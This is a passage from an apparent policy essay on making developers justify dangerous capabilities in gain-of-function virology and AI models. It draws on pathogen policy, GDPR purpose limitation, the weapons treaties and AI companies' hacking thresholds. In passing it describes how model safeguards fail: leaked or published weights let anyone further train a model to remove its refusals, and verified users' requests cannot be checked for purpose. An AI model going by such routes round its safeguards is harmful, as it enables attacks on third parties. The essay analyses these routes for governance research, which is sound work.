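Suppose four teams work on the same dangerous flu virus. The first tries to make the virus more contagious, so the team *seeks* a listed outcome. The second studies how the virus copies itself and finds that a mutant in its dish resists the standard drug, so the team has *achieved* a listed outcome by accident. The third grows the virus in low doses of the drug for months to learn how the drug works. This method makes resistance quite likely, even though the team isn't aiming for it, which is probably a *substantial risk*. The fourth swaps a gene whose role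 is unclear. The change might make the virus more contagious, so the project *could potentially* have a listed outcome.

Under the policy, a project has the potential for an outcome if experts in the field would generally expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", even if they aren't confident of it. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. The 2024 policy defined "reasonably anticipated" in nearly the same words. Neither policy gives a number, and the 2026 policy doesn't define "substantial risk", so the boundary between a banned project and a reviewable one depends on who is judging.

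The policy also treats likelihood and severity as separate conditions. Suppose experiment A has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a virus that could kill ten million people if it escaped, while experiment B has a one in five chance of producing one that could kill 5,000. Multiplying the chance by the deaths gives 10,000 for A and 1,000 for B. Yet experts might send only B to review because they consider A's dangerous outcome highly unlikely. A rule based on the product would avoid this, but it would require experts to distinguish a one in 1,000 chance from a one in 100,000 chance, which they usually can't do. It might also cover a large share of ordinary virology. A cutoff for likelihood is therefore defensible, though it will miss some of the worst cases.

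### The Boston University dispute

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University reported an experiment on why the omicron variant of Covid was relatively mild. They took an early strain of the virus, gave it omicron's spike protein (the part that sticks out from its surface) and infected mice that are very sensitive to Covid. According to Gillum and Vogel (2022), omicron killed none of the mice, the hybrid killed 80% and the early strain killed all of them.

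The hybrid was therefore deadlier than one parent but less deadly than the other. The 2017 framework covered the "enhancement" of a pathogen, but its definition didn't specify which parent to use for comparison. In The Brink's *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* (2022), the university compared the hybrid with the early strain and said there was no gain of function. Popular Science reported that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the experiments "unquestionably" gain-of-function.

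The university also argued that it had paid for the work itself, and that federal grants had only helped develop the tools. An official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) said the university should have discussed the experiment with the agency first. Lauer (2022), the NIH's deputy director for outside research, then asked in a letter why the paper cited five NIH grants. The university confirmed that it had funded the study and said the researchers would update the citations.

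Zimmer and Mueller found that the government was inconsistent. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration had published a similar experiment, and the agency said the rules didn't apply because it had set out to understand the virus, not to make it more potent. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins argued that research needs review whenever someone could anticipate that it might make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous than natural strains. Other scientists thought reviewers would probably have approved the Boston study anyway. The virologist Jesse Bloom considered the study fairly low-risk, partly because the virus circulating among people had already evolved to be very different from the variants in the experiment.

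Inglesby has the better argument about timing. The mice died after the decision to go ahead, so their deaths can't show whether the researchers should have sought a review first. Before the experiment, it was at least conceivable that the hybrid would combine omicron's ability to spread with the early strain's deadliness. The study wasn't necessarily reckless, since a project that needs a review may still deserve approval.

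The 2026 policy addresses part of the argument about funding by requiring institutions that receive federal research funds to check all their life sciences research against the definitions, even if someone else pays for it. But the definitions still refer to "enhancing" an agent without specifying which strain to compare it with, so a similar dispute could happen again.

### Why computer models fall outside the ban

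The ban covers research "with a biological agent", which the policy defines as a physical thing, such as a microorganism or a component of one. Training a genome model isn't covered, because the model is software. A team could use the model to design a more contagious virus without breaching the ban, but the policy would apply as soon as the team asked for federal money to make the virus.

The policy doesn't explain this exemption. The most likely reason is that a design can't infect anyone until somebody builds it. Chan and colleagues find that AI has so far helped people more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work, and that no published study has shown that a new human pathogen designed by AI works in the laboratory. The administration may also have been reluctant to restrict a field it is promoting. Nextgov notes that biotechnology is a priority of the administration's Genesis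 Mission, launched in November 2025 to speed up research with AI.

Requiring a justification only when someone wants to build the virus makes sense for a laboratory that depends on federal grants. It makes less sense for a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, because a person who wants to make a weapon is unlikely to apply for a grant and so would probably never be asked for a justification.

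The policy has only one sentence about the group of agencies that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene to monitor AI in biology. It sets deadlines for many other tasks but none for this group, and it doesn't give the group power to review or stop a project. The 2024 policy offered only voluntary guidance on computational work.

### How AI companies word their thresholds

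AI companies mostly identify dangerous capabilities by listing dangerous results. The table summarises some thresholds from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The wording of OpenAI's High levels comes from *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, and the wording of its higher Critical level comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

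| Area | Company | What the model must be able to do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, a potentially catastrophic weapon | Not specified |
| Known biological or chemical threats | OpenAI (High) | Give novices meaningful help in creating one | Tools available in 2021 |
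| New biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic | Replace the rare specialist that a well-funded team would otherwise need | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI (Critical) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Not specified |
| Automated AI research | OpenAI (High) | Help as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The company's researchers in 2024 |
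| Automated AI research | Anthropic | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or help double the pace of AI progress | Progress without much help from AI |

Several of these thresholds use a fixed point of comparison, which the Boston dispute lacked. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, and four successive models raise it to 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. Each model adds only five percentage points to the previous figure, so perhaps none would cross a threshold measured that way, even though the last is twenty points above the 2021 level. A fixed baseline works better for a trigger, though a reviewer weighing the harm of one more model would also want to know what people can already get elsewhere.

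These abilities are hard to measure, partly because researchers can't ethically ask novices to build a real weapon. They use substitute tasks instead, and the results vary. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 153 participants in which models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks. In a different study, novices using AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those who had only the internet. A regulator could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which type of test it chose. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

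Under Anthropic's policy, assessing automated research involves checking whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. If better algorithms and more computation together normally make training nine times as effective each year, an 81-fold gain in one year counts as double the pace, because it equals two years' progress (9 × 9). The company must then judge whether AI plausibly caused much of the increase, rather than extra staff or computing power.

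On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, met the Critical threshold for hacking skills. It tightened security and paused internal uses of the model that didn't meet the new standard. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. A "cannot rule out" standard resembles the "could potentially" category for pathogens. It protects against weak tests, but it may apply to more and more models as they improve and dangerous capabilities become harder to rule out.

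### Intended, predicted and measured capabilities

The pathogen policy's words "seeks", "risk" and "achieves" correspond to three kinds of evidence that a trigger for AI could use.

An intended capability is one the developer is trying to build. A regulator can ask about intentions before training begins. The makers of LucaVirus set out to model viruses, so they would have had to justify that aim. But Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, so a trigger based only on intentions would have missed its hacking skill. Such a trigger would also encourage developers to describe their aims vaguely.

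A predicted capability is one that experts expect to appear, whether or not anyone wants it. A trigger based on predictions can also apply before training, when the capability is easiest to leave out and there is no model to steal. But it is only as reliable as the predictions, and a developer that wants to avoid review has a reason to predict that its model will be harmless.

Measuring a capability gives the firmest evidence, but only after the capability exists. The developer then has to justify keeping something it spent a great deal of money to create, and will be strongly tempted to find a purpose for it. Testing during training reduces this problem. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The reasons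 were partly the early evidence about Astra and partly a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

A duty to justify could use all three, as the pathogen policy does by joining them with "or". Before training, developers would have to justify the dangerous capabilities they intend or expect. They would also have to justify any others they find through testing along the way.

### What each trigger would catch

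For the biology model, a list of subjects works fairly well. The trigger could be any training data from viruses that infect humans, which a reviewer can check by looking at the files. This would cover LucaVirus but not Evo 2. It would also cover some models needlessly, such as one that only identifies which virus a patient has. The trigger would have to apply to later training too. Chan and colleagues report that after researchers trained Evo 2 further on 110 harmful human viruses, it had a modest ability to identify Covid variants that evade immunity.

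A list of subjects works badly for the hacking model. Listing the obvious subject, computer security, could miss it, because a model can learn to hack well from ordinary programming even if the developer removes every security textbook from its data. Adding "programming" to the list would cover nearly every general-purpose model.

A list of results suits the hacking model better. The trigger could be the ability to turn flaws in well-protected systems into working attacks, which would exclude models that only find flaws for programmers to repair. For biology, the trigger might be the ability to predict which changes would help a human virus spread or escape immunity. That would exclude the diagnostic model, but it depends on good tests, and Chan and colleagues warn that models can pass some biology benchmarks by using simple clues such as sequence length.

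Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is the easiest trigger to apply. Developers can estimate it in advance with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of pieces of training data.

The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a quarter of the EU's 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because adding the dangerous data, human viruses, would hardly change the total, and almost any threshold would treat the model the same with or without it.

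Compute is a more useful measure for hacking, because hacking skill tends to improve as general-purpose models get larger and better trained. A threshold of 10^25 operations would still catch large models that are poor at hacking, and over time it would miss more of the models that are good at it. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a rate Anthropic uses as an illustration, a skill that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years.

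A regulator would therefore do better with different triggers for the two cases. For biology models, it could start with the training data and exempt models that tests show to be harmless. For general-purpose models, it could use compute to decide which ones to test for hacking ability, and require a justification only from developers whose models can carry out serious attacks.

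## Stating a purpose and keeping to it

A developer that has to justify a capability must state what it is for. The statement is worth little if it is vague or if the developer can quietly change it later. European data protection law has rules against both, and the treaties on biological and chemical weapons also have a rule about purpose. AI companies have begun to tie their models' hacking skills to a purpose by limiting who may use them.

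### The two halves of purpose limitation

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, an organisation may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". It must decide on the purpose by the time it collects the data, and state it clearly enough for the people concerned to understand. The purpose must also be lawful. "Improving our services" would usually be too vague, because people couldn't tell from it which data the organisation needs or when it should delete them.

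The other half of the rule bans incompatible later uses, but an organisation can still adopt a different purpose if it fits well enough with the original.

Suppose a bicycle-hire company records where each customer picks up and returns a bicycle, so that it can charge the right fare. A year later, it wants to use the records to decide where to build new docking stations. If the customers haven't consented to this and no law authorises it, Article 6(4) requires the company to consider five factors:

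1. **The link between the purposes.** Both concern running the hire service, so the link is close.
2. **The context of collection.** Customers would expect a hire company to study where its bicycles go.
3. **The nature of the data.** Regular trips to a clinic or a mosque can reveal something sensitive, which counts against the new use.
4. **The consequences for the people concerned.** A new docking station is unlikely to hurt anyone whose trips helped the company choose the site.
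5. **The safeguards.** The planners only need to count trips, so the company can remove the names first.

The docking stations would probably pass. Selling the records to an insurer that charges more to people who cycle late at night probably would not. Customers wouldn't expect it, it could cost them money, and removing the names would defeat the insurer's aim.

The law doesn't weight the factors, and the company does the assessment itself. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the criteria "somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary". A regulator can disagree and impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but it has to find out about the new use first.

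### What the recent reforms change

Britain has rewritten the rule on keeping to a stated purpose but has kept the requirement to state one. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces Article 6(4) of the UK GDPR with Article 8A, which lists almost the same five factors. According to the law firm Magrath, this part of the Act took effect on 5 February 2026.

The bigger change is a longer list of new uses that automatically count as compatible. The list still includes scientific research, along with several public purposes set out in an annex. An organisation relying on the annex can skip the compatibility assessment, but the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, explains in *What are the annex 2 compatibility conditions?* that the new use must still be necessary and proportionate for the listed purpose. Ministers can add to the annex with Parliament's approval,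 but only to protect certain public interests.

The Act is stricter about data collected with people's consent. An organisation that wants to reuse such data for research generally has to ask for consent again. This gives hospital patients who agreed to one study fairly strong protection, as long as the data still identify them.

The EU has not yet changed either half of this rule, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The GDPR already treats research as compatible with whatever purpose the data were collected for, and the proposal would clarify that research doesn't need to pass the compatibility test in Article 6(4). It would also define scientific research more broadly. The campaign group EDRi (2026) warns that companies could then avoid the test by presenting large-scale commercial AI development as research.

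Member states have tried to narrow the definition. A 2026 draft from the Council of the EU, which represents their governments, keeps the exemption but ties research to principles such as independence, public benefit and results that others can verify. A company training a secret commercial model might struggle to meet the last principle. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. However, Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), reports that talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own, which it expects to do in February.

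A duty to justify dangerous capabilities would face the same pressure. If "research" exempted a developer from keeping to its stated purpose, most developers of dangerous capabilities could claim the exemption, since nearly all of them do research.

### Describing a model with many uses

The first half of the rule is awkward for general-purpose AI. A company training a chatbot doesn't know whether its customers will use it to write wedding speeches or tax software. Regulators in France and Britain have decided that such a company must state a purpose anyway.

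The French regulator, the CNIL, requires a developer in this position to describe the type of system and the functions and capabilities the developer can reasonably foresee. "Development of a generative AI model" fails because it leaves out the capabilities, and "Development of a model to identify a person's age" because it leaves out the type. A developer could meet the requirement by describing a large language model that can answer questions, write text and computer code, translate, summarise and classify.

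CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) addresses the objection that models develop characteristics nobody anticipated. The regulator says the requirement to state a purpose should be adapted to AI but still apply. A developer therefore has to write down what it can foresee, though it doesn't have to predict every application.

The CNIL also recommends, but does not require, that developers name the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, the functions excluded by design and the conditions of use. Its examples of exclusions include limiting a language model to short texts and making a vision system too slow to analyse live video. A developer may add such limits after testing, when it knows more about what the system can do.

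The table gives invented examples of how two developers might fill in such a description. One makes a genome model for doctors and leaves out data on human viruses, and the other makes a general-purpose model that is good at programming.

| Part of the description | Status | Genome model | Programming model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Required | Genome model | Large language model |
| Foreseeable capabilities | Required | Predicts which mutations in human genes cause disease | Writes, explains, tests and repairs programs |
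| Riskiest capabilities | Recommended | Reveals a person's inherited risk of disease | Turns software flaws into working attacks |
| Functions excluded by design | Recommended | Analysing viruses that infect humans | None |
| Conditions of use | Recommended | Hospitals that the company has vetted | Anyone with an account |

In its *Generative AI second call for evidence*, Britain's regulator, the ICO, treats developing a model and developing an application based on it as separate purposes, even if one company does both. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on someone else's model can say quite precisely what the assistant is for. The model's developer can be less precise, but it still has to consider what kinds of applications might result and what functions the model will have. The ICO warns that a developer whose stated purpose is just "developing a generative AI model" will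 find it hard to explain why it needs particular kinds of data.

The ICO kept this position after a public consultation in which 12 of the 16 survey respondents agreed with its analysis. However, ICO (2024) reports that developers said in their detailed replies that they found it hard to be explicit about their purpose because the later uses are open-ended. Some civil society groups agreed that nobody could define a specific purpose when training a model, but they were not asking for developers to be excused. Respondents of all kinds asked for examples of a purpose that would be specific enough, and the ICO said it would consider including some in future guidance.

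### Do these descriptions constrain anyone?

Stated purposes constrain developers a little. Under a separate necessity test, organisations may use only the personal data they need for their purpose, so a narrow description limits what they can train on. But this gives developers a reason to write a long description. Adding even a short phrase, such as "detects emotions in text", may make another set of data relevant.

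Listing a capability also doesn't show that anyone needs it. The programming model's required entries would satisfy the CNIL whether or not the model could attack a hospital's network. Even if the company followed the recommendation and listed that capability as a risk, it could still release the model, because the guidance never requires the company to justify a dangerous capability it lists.

The exclusions are more useful because a tester can check them. If a developer writes that its genome model can't analyse human viruses, and this turns out to be false, a regulator can act without having to decide how dangerous virology is. A duty to justify could make this part of the CNIL's guidance compulsory. The developer would list the dangerous functions it had excluded and justify those it had kept.

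The GDPR wouldn't always make developers state a purpose and keep to it, because it only covers personal data. Human genomes often count as personal data, but virus genomes generally don't, so a developer could train a model only on the genomes of dangerous viruses and probably never have to state a purpose to a data protection regulator.

### Attaching the purpose to the model

The purpose stated for personal data can also stop applying once training turns the data into an anonymous model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to close this gap by attaching the purpose to the model itself.

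In one example, researchers at a university hospital use patients' recordings to train a model that detects depression from speech. The purpose rule protects the recordings during training. But with the right techniques, the trained model contains only parameters that don't identify any patient, so the hospital can sell it to an insurance company without breaking the rule.

The insurer runs the model on telephone calls from people applying for insurance. The model's predictions are personal data again, but they concern applicants who were never in the study, and the original purpose of the patients' data doesn't apply to them. An applicant could refuse consent, but the insurer might then refuse the application. The insurer could also build the model into a larger system for scoring risk, so that the word "depression" never appeared.

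The hospital might instead share the anonymised recordings and let the insurer train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore propose two rules. People may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes its training data were collected for. And anyone who trains a model on a dataset, even an anonymous one, must be able to prove what those purposes were.

Under this procedure, a developer would check where its data came from before training and assess how others might use the finished model, including in unintended ways. If any of those uses were high-risk, the developer would register the model in a public database. The developer would also need permission from a supervisory authority before releasing such a model for anyone to download. The authority could instead order "hosted access", where the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets suitable people use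 it remotely.

The proposal is much closer to a duty to justify than the GDPR is. The GDPR mainly protects the people whose data an organisation holds, while the proposal protects anyone on whom the model might be used. A rule on dangerous capabilities needs that wider scope, because the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered virus will usually have had nothing to do with the training data.

### Objections to a purpose for models

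The proposal works best for a model trained on data from one study. It is much harder to apply to a model trained on the open web, where people post recipes, obituaries and computer code for many reasons, but hardly ever to train a language model. If regulators applied the rule strictly, no company could lawfully train a language model on such data, but if they accepted a purpose as broad as "sharing information", the rule would permit nearly everything.

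The law firm Cripps' *Foreword and summary*, a reply to the ICO's consultation, supports purpose limitation but argues that the conventional version can't work for generative AI, because these models respond to unpredictable requests on an enormous scale. That is a good argument against asking developers to predict every use, but a weaker one against asking about one dangerous capability they have already found in testing.

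A strict rule would also block some good uses. Another hospital might discover that the depression model can pick up early signs of Parkinson's disease. Most of the patients would probably be delighted, but the rule would forbid this use because they gave their recordings for psychiatric research. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier aren't entirely consistent about this. Their definition limits a model to its original purposes, but elsewhere they allow compatible ones, and they give "medical care" as an example of a purpose. That would cover Parkinson's disease, but it might also cover a health insurer's programme for monitoring its customers, which is uncomfortably close to what they want to prevent.

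They reply to the general worry about lost research that people volunteer their data because they trust researchers to use it as agreed, so a purpose limit may lead to more research in the long run. This seems plausible for psychiatric patients, but it doesn't help much with virus genomes, because that data describes viruses rather than people who agreed to share it.

A stated purpose can also be hard to enforce. An insurer that has a copy of the model can run it privately, and an inspector may never know. Hosted access helps because the hospital can see who is using the model and stop them. But for biological weapons and cyberattacks, the worst users already intend to break the law, and a rule that restricts lawful uses won't deter them much. The purpose has to come with some physical or technical control over the capability.

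### The purpose rule in the weapons conventions

States have faced this problem with germs and chemicals. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, prohibits countries from developing, producing or keeping biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", rather than listing banned microbes. (Prophylactic means disease-preventing, as vaccines are.) So the treaty already contains a kind of duty to justify, although it falls on governments.

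Botulinum toxin shows why both the type and the quantity matter. It is one of the most poisonous substances known, and doctors inject it to treat muscle spasms and wrinkles, in doses so small that less than a gram of the pure toxin would supply the world's clinics for a year. A country with a few milligrams could easily have a medical reason, but no medical use could explain the 19,000 or so litres of concentrated toxin solution that Iraq admitted in the 1990s to having produced.

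United Nations inspectors in Iraq made good use of this sort of mismatch. Iraq had bought nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, while its hospitals needed perhaps 200 kilograms a year. It also claimed that its main production site, Al Hakam, made animal feed. In 1995 it finally admitted that it had run a weapons programme. The Convention has no inspectors of its own; those in Iraq could demand records and enter buildings because the Security Council had given them special powers after the Gulf War.

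Without inspectors, cheating can go on for a long time. The Soviet Union helped create the Convention and then secretly built a huge weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's role only in 1992.

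Countries spent several years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the system wouldn't catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets and its own defensive work. Cheating is hard to detect because the same steel tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and bacteria multiply so fast that a government could destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it from a single vial.

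Defensive work is especially hard to judge. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon planned to make a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered, in order to check whether the American vaccine still worked. The purpose was protective and the quantity would have been small, but a country planning an attack might begin with the same experiment and give the same explanation. The same problem arises when AI companies say a model needs to write attacks so that defenders can prepare for them.

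The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a similar rule and much better verification. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Countries must declare chemicals on the Convention's lists, and an international organisation sends inspectors to check. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks but can be made into mustard gas in one step. An inspector can compare how much thiodiglycol an ink factory bought with how much ink it made.

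This has worked well for declared stockpiles, the last of which the United States finished destroying in July 2023. It has worked less well when a government lies or uses an ordinary chemical. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine and sarin after joining. Chlorine isn't on the lists because the world uses millions of tonnes of it, including to clean drinking water. The purpose rule still made the chlorine attacks illegal, but inspectors couldn't have predicted them by measuring how much chlorine Syria had.

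These treaties consider both type and quantity, but a company can copy an AI model as often as it likes, so the number of copies it holds is no evidence of its purpose. The type of model is still informative, and so are the inputs used to build it. If a company claimed to be building a model for diagnosing inherited diseases but had collected thousands of results on how flu viruses spread between ferrets, the reviewer should ask why, much as the inspectors did about the growth medium. Inputs would rarely reveal that a model was meant for hacking.

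### Choosing who may use a capability

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried a different method of controlling hacking skills. They keep the capability on their own computers and choose who may use it, which is roughly what Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier mean by hosted access. Narrowing the model itself would have been hard for Anthropic, because the skill came with general training.

Project Glasswing began with organisations that Anthropic selected, mostly because they build or maintain software that many other people depend on. Apple can repair its own code, and the Linux Foundation supports open-source programs that run much of the internet. Membership is some evidence of purpose, because these organisations have an obvious reason to look for flaws in their own products and a lot to lose if an employee misuses the model. But small hospitals and town councils also have software to protect, and they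 are unlikely to be chosen as critical partners.

OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is open to more people. When OpenAI launched it in February 2026, individuals could apply by proving their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. Security researchers who wanted more permissive models could apply separately. Approved users still had to follow rules against stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission, and OpenAI used automated monitoring to look for misuse.

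Checking someone's identity deters criminals who want to stay anonymous and gives the company someone to ban or report, but it doesn't establish what a particular request is for. Suppose a verified security tester asks for help breaking into a bank's server. This is ordinary work if the bank has hired her and a crime if it hasn't, but the request might be identical in both cases.

A company could check the most dangerous requests more closely. It might ask the tester to place a code on the bank's server, which she could do only if the bank helped her or she had already broken in. Organisations that issue security certificates for websites use a similar check. But checking this way would slow down legitimate work, and it wouldn't suit someone looking for flaws in a program that runs on millions of other people's computers.

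These schemes are also weak at holding a company to its stated purpose, because the company can widen that purpose whenever it wants. No rule required Anthropic to show that its planned general release of models like Mythos was compatible with its stated purpose of protecting critical software.

The five factors in the GDPR would be a reasonable starting point for such a rule. In the case of Mythos, the purposes are partly linked, since some ordinary customers also repair software. The context changes from a limited group of known partners to almost anyone. The capability is dangerous, and most of the people who might be harmed are not customers. The decision would therefore depend almost entirely on the safeguards, such as filters that block requests to write attacks. A reviewer might still approve the wider release, especially if defenders had already used the time to repair the worst flaws.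 Anthropic would at least have to justify the release again, instead of relying on the argument it made for Apple and the Linux Foundation.

### When the weights are public or stolen

All of this depends on the company keeping the model's weights private. The weights are the parameters the model learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, where the company can't see what they ask, block a request or cancel their access. They can also train the model further to remove its refusals.

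In February 2023, Meta released a language model called LLaMA, sharing the weights only with researchers whose applications it had approved, and only for non-commercial research. About a week later, someone posted the weights on an internet forum, where anybody could download them. One recipient was enough to defeat both the screening and the limit on use. Project Glasswing is safer in this respect because its members can use the model without holding the weights. To steal them, someone would have to break into Anthropic or a company that runs the model for it.

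Meta later published the weights of newer Llama models openly, under a licence that banned military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the army had used an early Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no way to switch the model off. Within days it changed its policy to let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

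A licence can still influence companies that care about being sued, but it does very little to stop someone who wants to make a weapon. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, a reviewer would therefore have to consider everything the model could be used for, including uses that become possible with a little extra training. The developer could honestly say the model was built for vaccine research, but after publication that purpose would no longer limit what anyone did with it.

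## Whether a general-purpose model can be scoped in advance

A duty to justify dangerous capabilities works best if a developer can say something, before training a model, about what it will be able to do. Developers of general-purpose models have a serious objection to such a duty. They can argue that nobody can foresee which capabilities training will produce, and that nobody can leave out a dangerous capability without losing useful ones. If both claims are true, a company whose model turns out to be good at hacking could honestly say that it never chose the skill and couldn't have avoided it. Asking the company to justify that skill separately would make little sense, because the skill came with capabilities that have legitimate uses.

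*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes a legal version of this argument. Suppose a bank builds a system to predict which borrowers will repay. An evaluator knows what the system is for, what information it will receive and what a correct answer looks like. The evaluator knows none of this about a chatbot, because one customer uses it to write bedtime stories and another to draft contracts. These uses share little except the model's technical properties, such as its size, which are poor predictors of the harm it might do. Rules for the model itself are therefore "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", and Wang and colleagues would mostly regulate uses instead.

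That advice works well for loans and contracts, where a regulator can supervise the bank or the law firm. It doesn't help much with biological weapons, because no regulator supervises the people who would misuse a model to make them. A duty to justify also needs to cover only a few dangerous capabilities, so a developer wouldn't have to predict harmless uses such as bedtime stories. The duty would still fail if both of the developers' claims were true of those few capabilities.

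### What scaling trends can predict

While a model trains, its developer tracks the loss, which is the average of −ln p over all the words in a text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next word. (Perplexity is exp of this number, so a lower loss also means better prediction.) As training compute C increases, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve:

loss = E + a × C^(−b)

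E is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate E, a and b by training small models. Suppose E is 1.5, b is 0.05 and a small model has a loss of 2.5. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the part of the loss above 1.5 by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The loss falls to 2.39, then 2.29, then 2.21. The developer can calculate the 2.21 before paying for a training run that uses a thousand times as much compute.

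In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted fairly well how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems. But the report also described a reasoning test on which models had been getting worse as they grew. Extending that trend would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4, which in fact did very well.

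Overall loss is a poor guide to a specific skill, partly because the skill may make up very little of the text. A model could get much better at writing cyberattacks while its average loss hardly changed. Difficult tasks also take many steps, and a model may have to get all of them right. If an attack takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the attack with probability p^20:

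| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Steady progress on the individual steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in the ability to complete a whole attack. A developer that tests only whole attacks would see almost no sign of danger until shortly before the model became dangerous. Testing individual steps as well would give more warning. Real attacks fit this pattern less closely, since a model can often notice a mistake and try again.

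Forecasting specific capabilities is still an immature field. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which grew out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, includes predicting progress in AI capabilities in its research agenda and describes forecasting AI's effects on society as "very challenging".

### Where Mythos's hacking skill came from

Claude Mythos Preview is the best test of whether developers can foresee what a general-purpose model will be able to do, because its hacking skill improved so quickly. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company had not explicitly trained this skill. They wrote that it "emerged" from general improvements that also made the model better at repairing software.

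In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers tested whether models could turn flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs on web pages into working attacks. The company's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found the flaws itself but succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. The researchers also ran their models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to a complete takeover of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and got no further, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten programs.

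A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was true of Opus 4.6, but a regulator who assumed the same of the next model would have been wrong.

The word "emerged" is the company's own, and the company has some interest in using it because a skill that nobody chose is easier to excuse. A developer can also reward a model for a closely related skill, such as crashing programs to find bugs, without training it to attack. A reviewer could check for this by reading the list of training tasks.

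Still, the explanation is plausible. If hacking skill comes with general progress, rival companies should reach it at around the same time. Epoch AI reports that sceptics of the alarm over Mythos pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which performed about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks.

Outsiders could also have expected from the trend that AI models would learn to write serious attacks sooner or later. The AI Security Institute, which has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023, found that these skills were already improving rapidly before Mythos Preview.

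Even a forecast without a precise date is useful. A company that expected the skill within a year or so could have decided in advance who needed it and what to do if it arrived early. So the claim that developers can't foresee capabilities is too strong in this case, because they could have predicted the skill without knowing exactly when it would arrive.

The claim also gets weaker with experience. The first developer to encounter a new capability may have a good excuse, but its competitors have much less of one. Since April 2026, no company training a better programming model can reasonably say it was surprised when the model learned to hack.

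Models will still develop some abilities that their developers did not expect. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the early language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from the few English documents that quoted it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can similarly develop from data that a safety filter has approved as harmless.

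### How data filtering works

The claim about exclusion is easier to test, because researchers can train two models that differ only in their data. Data filtering removes material on a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe one of the most thorough public attempts in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted language models that knew little about biology related to weapons, but they worked with fairly harmless knowledge from the same areas to keep the research itself safe.

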